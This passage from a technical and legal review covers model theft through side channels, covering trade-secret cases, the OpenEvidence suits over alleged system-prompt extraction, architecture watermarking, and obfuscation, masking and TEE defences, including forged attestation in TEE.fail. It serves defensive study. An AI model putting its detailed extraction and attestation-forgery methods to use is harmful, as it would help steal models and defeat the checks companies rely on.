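The co-tenant has a better argument based on the limits the judges set. The judges wanted to protect companies from espionage that the companies could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented. Owners might have to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but the judges would not require "an impenetrable fortress". Researchers have published cache attacks on neural networks since 2018, so a company can anticipate them. It can also rent a whole machine instead of sharing one, which a lawyer could compare to putting up an ordinary roof.

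The Eleventh Circuit weakened this argument in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020). It wrote that a method of spying may be improper even if the owner took no measures against that particular method. The owner's precautions as a whole still have to be reasonable. The co-tenant would therefore probably lose. That outcome is less certain if the information came from power readings that the machine's operator shows to every user, because reading those is closer to looking at something in plain view.

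EU law leads to a similar result through different rules. Article 4 prohibits unauthorised access to files from which someone could deduce the secret, but a cache attack doesn't open any files, so the company would have to rely on the article's general ban on conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

Computer-misuse law fits these attacks poorly for the same reason. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they have. A co-tenant who runs the cache attack never enters the victim's part of the machine. Compulife's claim under Florida's anti-hacking law failed because the company did not show that the defendants had got past a "technological access barrier". A virtual machine is arguably such a barrier, but the cache attack works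 without crossing it. An attacker who tricks the victim into installing a spying browser extension, as in Hong and colleagues' antivirus example, would be much easier to prosecute.

### Whether reading emissions is like aerial photography

Emissions resemble the view from the aeroplane in some ways. They leave the owner's property without the owner intending it, an observer can record them from a lawful position, and blocking them can be expensive. But the du Pont judges also quoted the Restatement of Torts, an American legal reference work, which gives wiretapping and eavesdropping as examples of improper means, and recording a chip's emissions is similar to both.

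But DuPont had not sold its plant to anyone, whereas a manufacturer that sells a camera gives the buyer the chip and everything it emits. The judges also said that a competitor "can and must" examine a rival's products, including their components and methods of manufacture.

The comparison therefore depends on who owns the device. In the Kraken experiment, the antenna stood a metre from a graphics card. Measuring a competitor's card this way from the next office would be much like taking the aerial photographs, while measuring one's own card would be ordinary reverse engineering. A hospital employee who secretly fixes a probe to an ultrasound machine is closer to the photographers than to the buyer, because the machine belongs to the hospital.

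### The customer who breaks the terms of use

Compulife sells software that compares life-insurance prices, which it keeps in an encrypted database. Anyone could get individual quotes from its website, but its competitors used a program to collect millions of them. The first trial judge found no misappropriation because every quote was public. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in 2020. It reasoned that enough quotes together could amount to the secret database, and that it might be improper to use a program to collect more quotes than any person could. It sent the case back for a new decision.

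The competitors lost the second trial and had to pay about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages. The appeal court upheld this in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman* (Brasher, 2024). Judge Brasher emphasised that collecting data automatically is often legitimate, but these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work. He called this deceptive and compared it to the photographs in *du Pont*.

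NightVision's billions of requests resemble those in Compulife in that any customer can see one token's log-probability, but nobody could collect billions of them by hand. However, Compulife's quotes were pieces of the secret database, whereas NightVision's customer has to calculate the model's width from the log-probabilities, which is more like reverse engineering. The Compulife defendants didn't raise reverse engineering as a defence, so the judges left the question open. Li's method would be harder still to call espionage, because it only involves asking factual questions.

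Lying to get access makes the customer's legal position much worse, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Anthropic accuses competitors of using fraudulent accounts and breaching its terms of service and regional restrictions. It would still have to show that they acquired a secret, which could be difficult because customers pay to see a model's answers.

The closest recent cases concern OpenEvidence, which sells an AI assistant for doctors and sued three competitors in 2025. It accused Pathway Medical and Doximity of trying to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model. Pathway's lawyers argued that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. They also said that Pathway had obtained nothing, according to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret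 Law*. Courts could treat queries meant to extract a system prompt either as a breach of duty or as reverse engineering, according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026*.

No court settled the question. OpenEvidence dropped the first suit after Doximity bought Pathway, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports. That suit also included an anti-circumvention claim. The third competitor, Veracity Health, settled in autumn 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). OpenEvidence had accused it of asking more than 600 questions to build a similar model, but never claimed that this took a trade secret. The law firm Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone can observe a model's answers.

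In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence alleged that executives had posed as doctors to get access. Steptoe notes that OpenEvidence withdrew its trade-secret claim when Doximity asked the court to dismiss the suit. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns let the claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment proceed, according to 何 (2026) in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*. His decision meant only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The companies settled in October, Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

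A breach-of-contract claim is therefore the safest one against an interface customer. Steptoe advises AI companies to prohibit model extraction, reverse engineering and large-scale collection of outputs in their terms, and to make customers accept those terms before getting access. In the EU, breaking the terms may also violate trade-secret law, because Article 4 makes it unlawful to use a secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use. A computer-fraud claim is less certain if the customer gave a real name and only broke the terms, especially after Van Buren.

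These contracts don't help against the co-tenant, who has an agreement with the cloud provider but usually none with the victim.

### Patents and copyright

Trade-secret law gives a company no exclusive right to its design, so a competitor who discovers the design properly can use it. But a patent holder can prevent others from using an invention no matter how they learned of it, so a patent could stop even a buyer who lawfully measures a camera from using its design.

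In return for protection, a patent makes the design public. The patent application also has to be specific. In Recentive v. Fox (2025), as Steptoe explains, a US appeal court held that applying general machine-learning steps in a new field is an abstract idea and so can't be patented. A detailed description of a new architecture is more likely to qualify, but competitors can also learn more from it. A company gives up less by publishing a design that its customers could measure anyway.

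Copyright is less useful because it protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea or the method, and a competitor who rebuilds a network from a trace writes new code. In the second Compulife appeal, the judges refused to protect parts of the software that followed industry standards or that a programmer could write in only a few ways. Filter sizes and strides would probably be unprotected for similar reasons, since engineers choose them for how well they work. The judges left open whether the arrangement of Compulife's code as a whole deserved protection, and a company might make the same argument for its arrangement of layers.

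It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all, because an automated training process produces them, not a person. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) raises the related question of whether anyone holds copyright in a model's answers. If nobody does, a competitor who trains on them may not be infringing anything.

### Proving that a competitor copied the design

All of these claims require evidence, and a competitor can always say its own engineers came up with the same network. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting a hidden mark in the architecture and using a cache attack to find it in a suspected copy.

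The method is for networks that an automated search builds from repeated blocks. Before the search, the owner picks a chain of up to four connections in each type of block and assigns each one a random operation, such as pooling or a particular kind of convolution. The search then designs the rest of the block around this chain. Each operation in the chain needs the previous one's output, so a copier can't change the order.

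To check a suspected copy, the owner runs it and records its matrix multiplications with Flush+Reload, using an extended version of Yan and colleagues' attack. The owner then looks for the marked operations in the right order and ignores any others, so decoy operations don't hide the mark. Retraining the weights doesn't hide it either.

The mark reduces accuracy by up to 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and 1.2 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Lou and colleagues call this negligible, but a company that has paid for a long search might not want to give up 1.2 points.

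A copier could try to remove the mark by deleting operations. When Lou and colleagues deleted one of the four marked operations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 96.5 percent to between 55.6 and 93.4 percent, depending on which one they deleted. They emphasise the largest drop, but a copier who happened to delete the right operation would lose only about three points. Distilling the original into a network with a different design would remove the mark completely.

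Lou and colleagues calculate that another network from the same search would contain the mark by chance less than 0.03 percent of the time. This assumes that the search chooses every operation equally often, which their own results contradict. They also found no match in 100 searches, but that only makes a match rate above about 3 percent unlikely. An owner could reduce the risk of a chance match by choosing operations that the search rarely picks.

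A matching mark is evidence of copying but not of improper means, because someone who lawfully measured a device and rebuilt its network would reproduce the mark too. The match would help the owner rebut a claim of independent derivation, and the outcome would then depend on how the competitor obtained the design.

The owner also has to be able to run the suspected copy. Lou and colleagues consider a product that a competitor distributes inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that keeps code secret even from the machine's operator. The owner can install the product on a computer they control and measure it there, much as a camera's buyer can measure the camera. If the competitor runs the network only on rented servers, the owner would have to rent space on the same server to spy on it, and could face an espionage claim in turn.

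A court could order the competitor to reveal its design, but the owner's suit must first survive a motion to dismiss. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, which concerned former xAI employees. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. A mark found in a competitor's product could help an owner survive such a motion.

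## Defences that change what the computation reveals

Developers can make a neural network harder to copy by changing the computation so that its signals reveal less. Most defences protect either the architecture, by hiding the sequence and size of the operations, or the weights, by hiding the values the chip computes. Fake layers can mislead an attacker who is counting layers, but the chip still multiplies by the real weights, so the attacker can still use correlation power analysis to test guesses for them. Mixing random numbers into the calculations can hide the weights, but it doesn't change how long each layer takes, so timing can still reveal information about the architecture.

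### Padding, useless operations, shuffling and decoys

Hong and colleagues, who reconstructed MalConv from a single cache trace, proposed four ways for a framework to disguise an architecture. They focused on the framework because protecting the cache would require changes throughout a cloud provider's systems, and an attacker might then find another signal. They described the drawbacks of the four defences but did not quantify them.

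One defence is to pad matrices with a random number of zeros, so that multiplications take longer. This makes an exact reconstruction from one trace difficult, but an attacker who can observe several runs can remove the noise. Suppose the framework adds between 0 and 99 columns, chosen at random for each run. If the attacker can measure the sizes exactly, the smallest size in 300 traces has a 95 percent chance of being the true one (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). Padding by the same amount every time would prevent this, but the attacker would then recover a slightly larger design that probably works just as well.

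A framework can also add useless operations, such as layers that pass on their input unchanged or branches whose results the network doesn't use. Hong and colleagues expect that a few of these would delay the attacker by only a few hours, while a large number would slow the network down considerably and might still not prevent reconstruction. An attacker can filter out useless operations that vary between runs by keeping only the operations that appear in every trace, but collecting more traces doesn't help to identify those that are the same in every run.

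Shuffling changes the order of operations that don't depend on each other, such as those in MalConv's two branches. The traces then differ between runs, and the number of candidate architectures grows exponentially. Shuffling also uses more memory because the framework has to store more intermediate results. However, an attacker might learn more from many shuffled traces than from one ordinary trace. Only operations in different branches can swap places, so the attacker could work out which operations belong to the same branch. Shuffling layers also doesn't protect a plain chain such as VGG, because every layer needs the output of the one before.

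Finally, the framework can run decoy networks on the same machine, so that their operations mix with the real network's. Again, the attacker would need more than one trace, and could then search for sequences that keep recurring, as Hong and colleagues did to find the blocks of ProxylessNAS-CPU. The decoys also slow the real network down.

### Automatic obfuscation

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that automatically disguises a network without changing its output. The tool can make eight kinds of change, such as splitting a convolutional layer into smaller ones and joining their outputs, or surrounding a filter with zeros to make it look larger. Splitting a layer in two slows that layer down by 21 to 27 percent, and adding a layer that always outputs zero can more than double the time, so the tool applies these changes only in some places. The user decides how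 much slower the network may become, and a search algorithm looks for the combination of changes that best misleads a simulated attacker.

The simulated attacker is a neural network trained on traces from thousands of randomly generated networks. It could identify the layers of undisguised networks almost without error from their running time, memory traffic and cache use on a graphics processor. After the tool disguised ResNet-18, the attacker's predicted sequence was 44 edits away from the true sequence of 18 layers. In a separate test on one disguised convolutional layer with 64 input channels and 128 filters, the attacker estimated 207 channels and 93 filters. The disguise slowed the ResNet-18 network and the single layer by only 2 percent each.

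The tool makes its changes before the product is released, so they are the same in every run and an attacker can't average them out. But an attacker who has the tool can learn to reverse them. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) used the tool to disguise 2,000 random networks, then trained a translation model, like those for human languages, to turn a disguised sequence of layers back into the original. On 200 random networks, the model reduced the attacker's error by 52 percent on average.

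This works because the tool's choices follow predictable patterns. Ahmadi and colleagues propose an alternative called ReDLock, which chooses the number and type of changes at random. The error of their own attack was 2.16 times as high against ReDLock. Other defences they discuss are weak or slow. Adding 5 to 30 percent random noise to the memory signals raised the error rate of Hu and colleagues' attack only from 0.08 to 0.16. Hardware that hides memory addresses makes a network about ten times slower.

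A competitor may not need to reverse the disguise, because reading the disguised sequence correctly gives them a design that can do the same job and runs only 2 percent slower. The original design is more useful for fooling the product. Ahmadi and colleagues report that adversarial examples succeeded 51.7 percent more often, on average, with the recovered architecture than with the disguised one.

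### Splitting a number into random shares

Masking protects the weights by splitting each sensitive value into random shares, so that no single step depends on the value itself. The arithmetic is easiest to follow modulo 256, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256, as an 8-bit register does automatically.

Suppose the input is 77 and the secret weight is 3. The chip picks a random number, 200, as one share. The other is 77 − 200 = −123, which is 133 modulo 256. It multiplies each share by 3:

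3 × 200 = 600, which leaves 88

3 × 133 = 399, which leaves 143

The two results, 88 and 143, add up to 231, which is 3 × 77. In the next run, the chip might split 77 into 10 and 67, giving products of 30 and 201, which also add up to 231.

Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the input. An attacker who correctly guesses that the weight is 3 would expect the signal to match the binary digits of 231, but the chip handles only random-looking numbers such as 88 and 143. The method also works for a long weighted sum, because the chip can sum each share's products separately. The method roughly doubles the computation and requires new random numbers for every run.

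Neural networks normally use ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result, and the sign of the result can leak information about the input. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) give the example of subtracting a random 8-bit number from an 8-bit input. The result is positive about 75 percent of the time if the input is above 128, but only 25 percent of the time if it is below 128. They computed the sign in circuits designed to draw constant power, but could still detect a leak from that step after 40,000 traces. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), a later design used modular arithmetic in the network itself to make it more suitable for masking, and passed a leakage test with up to 1 million traces.

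### Why activation functions are expensive to mask

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the chip must determine the sign of the whole value, which it can't do from the shares separately. In 8-bit arithmetic, the numbers from 128 to 255 usually stand for negative numbers, so 200 means −56 and 133 means −123. If 200 and 133 are the shares of 77, both are negative, and applying ReLU to each would give 0 + 0 = 0 instead of 77. The chip can't add the shares first either, because that would produce the number the shares are meant to hide.

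MaskedNet solves this one binary digit at a time. Its network's weights are all +1 or −1, and its activation function outputs only the sign, which is simpler than ReLU. Computing that sign still takes a chain of 19 small look-up tables. Each table adds one digit from the two shares and passes the carry, hidden by a new random bit, to the next table. The result is in a different form from the original shares, so the chip must convert it before the next layer can use it. Masking raised the running time from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, a factor of about 2.3 (2.8 in the abstract). It also raised the number of look-up tables on the chip by a factor of 2.7.

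*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), a later design, masks every operation, including the additions. One masked addition takes 100 cycles, so the chip works on 101 sums at once to maintain its speed. Masking increased the running time by only 3.5 percent but made the circuit 5.9 times as large, mainly because it has to store all the unfinished sums. These figures are for a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

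BoMaNet does not hide the layer settings. The chip performs about one addition per cycle, so the time each layer takes still indicates how many weights it has. The network has about 2.84 million weights and takes 2.85 million cycles unmasked and 2.94 million masked. Dubey and colleagues accept this leak and compare the network to a cipher, whose design can be public as long as the key is secret. They argue that an attacker with only the settings may lack the data or computing power to train a copy. That is reasonable for a product with a public architecture, but the defence doesn't help a company whose main secret is the architecture.

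### Testing for leaks

Researchers often test a defence without trying to recover any weights. They record one group of traces with the same input every time and another with random inputs, then check whether the average signals differ:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For each group, m is the average signal, s is the signal's standard deviation and n is the number of traces. The researchers calculate t for every moment of the trace. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

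Whether a chip passes the test depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 0.02 and each group has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 traces in each group, t is about 1.4 and the chip passes. With a million in each, t is about 14 and the chip fails, although the leak is the same. A pass means only that the test found no leak with that number of traces.

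How well masking works also depends on the type of attack. An ordinary correlation attack on MaskedNet succeeded after about 200 traces without masking, but still failed after 100,000 with it. However, masking with two shares removes the secret's effect only on the average signal. The secret still affects how much the signal varies, and an attack that used this variation succeeded after 3,700 traces. Dubey and colleagues ran this attack to check that their measurements were good enough, and point out that more shares can protect against it. More shares would also add overhead.

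Dubey and colleagues applied the standard leakage test to BoMaNet with 2 million traces, which took a week to collect, and found a leak only at the beginning of the run. They attribute it to the input rather than the weights. They also tested for leaks in the variation of the traces and found none in the full design with 1 million traces. But they did find one with 500,000 traces when they put 32 copies of one building block on a chip to strengthen the signal.

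### Interchangeable weights for the Edge TPU

Masking requires control over individual hardware operations, so a developer can't add it to an Edge TPU that is already on the market. *No TPU Left Behind*, by a team that includes three of the four TPUXtract researchers, describes a way to protect the weights by changing how the developer trains the network. The developer trains several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. A two-layer network with eight versions of each layer has 8 × 8 = 64 possible combinations.

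For each small batch of training examples, the software picks one version of each layer at random and updates only those. Every version therefore learns to work with every version of the other layers. Training also penalises versions that are too similar. (The printed formula would do the opposite, because it subtracts the similarity from the total that training minimises. The paper's description of the experiments has it the right way round.)

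The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between alternatives, so the network chooses by multiplication. With three versions X, Y and Z, it selects Y by computing 0 × X + 1 × Y + 0 × Z. For convolutional layers, Google's software requires fixed weights, so the chip has to run all the versions, in random order, and multiply the unwanted results by zero, which makes the defence slow.

| Network | Versions | Accuracy | Time per input | Size | Training time |
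|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two layers | 2 | 96.6% → 97.2% | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Handwritten digits, two layers | 8 | 96.6% → 96.1% | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| CIFAR-10 images, six layers | 2 | 72.4% → 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 87.4% → 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | 2.7 times |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the added time could be a problem. Protecting just two layers of EfficientNet raised the time per picture from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, so a camera that could have processed 51 pictures a second would process only 16.

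The leakage test shows a partial improvement. In the digit network with two versions, the highest t fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. In EfficientNet, it fell from 511 to 146 in the first layer and from 285 to 146 in the second. The next three layers had only one version each, but they also leaked less because the protected layers sent them slightly different data in every run. All these values are still far above 4.5.

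With eight versions and a much stronger penalty for similarity, most t-values in the digit network's second layer fell below the threshold of 4.5, though the peak stayed slightly above it. The first layer still reached 42. This test used 20,000 traces, while the test that gave a t of 101 used 100,000. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, 42 would become about 94 with 100,000 traces, and a value just below the threshold would rise to about 10.

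The researchers attribute the first layer's high values to the input. The test compares fixed inputs with random ones, and the first layer processes these directly, so the test would show a difference there even if the weights were well hidden. This makes it hard to tell how well the defence protects the first layer's weights, which are the easiest to attack.

The researchers say that security improves quadratically while the cost grows linearly with the number of versions. Their own formula gives a less favourable picture:

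t ≤ K / √(A × (V − 1)/V × d² + B)

V is the number of versions, d is the smallest distance between the weights of any two versions, and K, A and B are constants for a given setup. Only the distance is squared. If d stays the same, going from two versions to eight raises (V − 1)/V from 0.5 to 0.875, which lowers this limit on t by at most 24 percent. In the digit network's second layer, the versions also moved closer together as their number grew. Making the versions more different is therefore more useful than adding more.

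The researchers measured leakage but did not try to recover the weights. An attacker would need only one version of each layer, because any combination of versions works. With three versions, a particular one is in use at a given moment in only a third of the runs, so the correlation for its weights should be about a third as strong, and the attacker would need roughly nine times as many traces. The random choice reaches the network as an extra input, so someone who controlled the device's software might be able to bypass the defence by keeping that input constant.

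The defence leaves the layer settings visible. The researchers assume that the attacker already knows them, and they used methods from TPUXtract to find the layers in their own traces. Each protected convolutional layer shows up as two or three computations, one for each version, so a trace may also reveal how many versions there are. A company that also wants to hide its architecture would need another defence.

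### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can often learn how a defence works from a published paper or by studying a device they own. A fair test should therefore assume that they know the method but not the random numbers it uses. NeurObfuscator did well against an attacker trained on ordinary networks, but much worse against one trained on networks it had obfuscated. A defence for weights has shown the same pattern.

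Ding and colleagues designed *MACPruning* (2025) as a lower-overhead alternative to masking and shuffling. In each run, the first layer randomly skips some of the pixels that matter least to the result. This shifts the later operations in time and changes the running sums, so an attacker can no longer predict them. According to the original analysis, the number of traces needed to recover the weights grows exponentially.

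Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) got around this defence in *Double Strike*. For each pixel, the program first checks whether the pixel is important and, if it isn't, whether to skip it. The three possible outcomes leave patterns of different length and shape in the trace. The researchers used these patterns to find the important pixels, which the program never skips, and analysed only those parts of the traces. On a microcontroller, they targeted the first eight weights of each unit in the first layer and recovered 96 percent of the important ones.

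They had to write their own version of MACPruning because the original code was not public, so the original might leak differently. But they argue that better programming would not be enough, because even a version without these visible checks treats important pixels differently from the others. They also describe how an attacker could exploit this difference.

Random delays have a similar weakness. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* describes a defence for microcontrollers that adds them to disguise how long each activation function takes. The defence made a layer of 4,096 units 2.8 to 11 percent slower and considerably reduced the leakage. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) found that delays alone did not stop an attacker who had recorded examples of each function beforehand. Its own method makes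 five common functions, including ReLU, take exactly 108 cycles for every tested input. This leaves no timing difference that averaging could reveal, but the more complicated functions have to be approximated, which introduces small errors. The number of units in a layer would still affect how long the whole layer takes.

Energy use is harder to compare than speed. Mohammadi and colleagues list the overheads of nine kinds of defence, but mostly say only whether time, power or chip area increases. They report that masking increases power use moderately, and that shuffling and added noise also increase it. Energy use could matter more than speed for a battery-powered camera. The overhead figures for *No TPU Left Behind* don't include energy, but a chip that works three times as long on each picture probably uses considerably more energy.

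## Defences that keep the attacker away from the hardware

Protecting two layers of a network on the Edge TPU made it about three times as slow. A company can avoid this kind of slowdown by keeping attackers from taking measurements. How to do this depends on the attacker. Renting a whole machine keeps out other tenants but not the cloud provider's staff, and a manufacturer has little control over a camera once a customer has taken it home.

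### Separating co-tenants

The attacks on shared caches and GPU partitions all need a program on the victim's machine, so the simplest protection is not to share the machine. The victim then pays for capacity it may not use. For example, a network that fits into the smallest GPU partition might need only a seventh of the GPU. There may be no extra cost for large language models, because they usually fill whole machines anyway, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*. Renting a whole GPU in a shared server is cheaper than renting the whole server but leaves some risk, since GPUs in one server can leak information to each other.

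A provider that shares machines between customers can stop merging identical pieces of memory, which prevents Flush+Reload between virtual machines but not Prime+Probe. The server then needs more memory, because if ten virtual machines each load the same 1 GB library, it has to store 10 GB instead of 1 GB.

Providers can also restrict access to power readings and performance counters. Even virtual machines with encrypted memory may need this protection, because researchers have used power readings to recover bytes of an AES key from AMD's version of these machines. AMD replied that its current system has a setting that restricts or disables access to those readings. Such restrictions hurt honest users, who need the data to save energy or find out why a program is slow. They also wouldn't have stopped the attack on the GH200, in which the attacker only counted reads of its own memory.

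The European standards body ETSI wants shared AI accelerators to isolate users from each other, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. NVIDIA designed its GPU partitions to do this, but researchers using one partition identified models running in another, so a provider would have to test the isolation rather than rely on the product description.

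### Locking down a device

Manufacturers can encrypt a device's memory so that nobody can read the network from the memory chips. Intel (2026) lists memory encryption among its processors' protections, along with verified start-up and a circuit that detects attempts to cause errors by disturbing the chip. Encryption adds work to every memory access, and it doesn't stop power analysis, because the chip computes with decrypted weights.

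With secure start-up, the device checks the manufacturer's digital signature before it runs any software. An attacker who buys the device then can't load other networks onto it to make templates for an attack like TPUXtract, but could make them on a development board instead.

Secure start-up also requires the manufacturer to guard its signing keys and supply updates. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists an authentication flaw in the start-up firmware of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin devices, a family that includes one of BarraCUDA's targets. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw in an update, which protects only the devices that receive it.

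Tamper-resistant packaging makes it harder to get a probe close to the chip. For example, a manufacturer can surround the chip with a fine wire mesh and have the device erase its keys if someone cuts it. Such packaging would have hindered Batina and colleagues as well as the TPUXtract researchers, but it adds parts, makes repairs harder and can trap heat. An attacker could still measure the current the whole device draws, although this signal is less detailed.

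The safest option is to keep the valuable part of the network on a server, since a buyer can't measure layers that aren't on the device. The company then has to pay for servers, and the product needs a connection and loses the speed and privacy of running on the device.

Splitting the network between device and server doesn't always reduce the amount of data sent to the server. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but the convolutional layer used earlier to explain Cache Telepathy outputs 128 × 3,136 = 401,408. Running the first layers on the device also exposes the weights that are easiest to recover by power analysis. A competitor can still train a copy of the network on the server's answers.

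### What a trusted execution environment encrypts

A company that rents hardware may also want to protect its model from the cloud provider. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) provide a hardware-protected area for this purpose, an approach the industry calls confidential computing. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main types. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the GPU.

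How well it protects the weights depends on where they are:

| Location | Protection |
|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted |
| Connection between main processor and GPU | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted, but the hardware blocks unauthorised programs |
| Circuits that do the calculations | Not encrypted, because they need the actual numbers |

AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* explains that AMD also encrypts the processor's registers when a virtual machine returns control to the provider's software. For the connection to the GPU, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a shared buffer that holds only encrypted data. According to Jain and colleagues, encrypting the GPU's memory as well would be too slow because the GPU reads the weights every time it runs the network.

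Jain and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, say that these environments increase response time by about 10 to 20 percent and that most language models therefore run without them. The environments also protect only supported hardware. If a model runs on several racks, the ordinary network between them is outside the protected area, and one unsupported machine is enough to expose part of the model.

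Before sending its weights, the company can use remote attestation to check what is running on the rented machine. The processor calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the loaded software. It puts the hash in a report and signs the report with a key that the company can trace to the chip's manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the hash is the expected one, the company sends the key that decrypts the weights.

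A valid attestation report is evidence that a genuine chip with known firmware is running the expected code. As Rezabek (2026) emphasises, it doesn't establish where the chip is. The expected code can also still leak information through a side channel.

### Patterns that encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the numbers a program stores, but not how long the program takes, which parts of memory it reads or how much power the chip draws.

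*TDXRay*, a 2026 study by researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, demonstrates this for virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. According to AMD's notice about the study, also titled *TDXRay*, software on the host machine can trace which memory pages, and even which cache lines, the protected machine uses. Intel says in its own 2026 notice of the same title that developers can prevent the leak by following its programming guidelines. AMD considers such attacks outside the threats its own system is designed to stop, and recommends constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data.

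Constant-time code can prevent a weight's value from affecting the timing, but it is less useful for hiding an architecture. A large layer still takes longer than a small one unless the company also adds padding or decoy operations.

The encrypted data can also leak information, because current server TEEs encrypt deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data. If a program stores 5, then 9, then 5 again at one address, an observer sees X, Y and X and learns that the first and third values are the same. If the observer knows that one of them was 5, they also know the other.

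AMD's Zen 5 processors include a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the provider's software, according to AMD's *SNPeek*. The feature doesn't hide the data from someone who reads the signals between the processor and its memory modules.

### TEE.fail and forged attestation reports

Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack in October 2025 that reads those signals, and they summarise it in *TEE.fail* (2026). The attacker needs control of the operating system and physical access to the server, to place a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. A remote customer or an ordinary co-tenant can't do this, but a dishonest hosting company can.

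Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that the attack takes three minutes once the equipment is ready, though another account gives about fifteen.

The researchers recovered a secret attestation key on Intel's servers, which let them sign false reports that software was running inside a TEE. They also bypassed NVIDIA's GPU protection by presenting a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, they ran a language-model application without any protection, and it still passed these attestation checks. They extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's servers.

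A dishonest operator could use a forged report to persuade a company to send the key to its weights. The operator would then have the complete model, without recovering it one weight at a time by power analysis. Chuang and colleagues broke the check that a company would rely on before releasing its weights, but they didn't report stealing a commercial model this way.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared shortly before TEE.fail. Both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with DDR5. WireTap reads encrypted data passively, whereas Battering RAM interferes with memory addresses. Intel (2025) says a mode that checks memory integrity can provide additional protection against Battering RAM. That mode probably wouldn't prevent TEE.fail, because the attacker can read data on the memory bus without changing it.

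Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel had described the limits of its encryption in 2021. But Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection against "simple physical attack", including memory probing, among TDX's aims, so a customer who read only that list could reasonably have expected more protection.

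Intel also told the researchers that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors. The companies chose deterministic encryption to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining this capacity with stronger encryption needs more research. Firmware is easier to fix, and in December 2025 AMD announced updates for a different attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack also required physical access and was out of scope.

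AMD's next server processors, codenamed Venice, include "physical and side-channel attack mitigations", according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026). The article doesn't explain the mitigations or mention TEE.fail. Systems from AMD's partners were due in the last quarter of 2026.

Attackers don't always need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that exploits flaws in how AMD's processors set up memory connections at start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious cloud host could use software alone to read and change a protected machine's memory, and could also forge attestation reports.

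### Checking who owns the machine

The encryption in existing processors can't be replaced, so the main response to TEE.fail has been to check whether a machine is in a secure data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying attestation to the hardware of a known data centre. Some blockchain services are also introducing lists of individual processors they know are in safe places.

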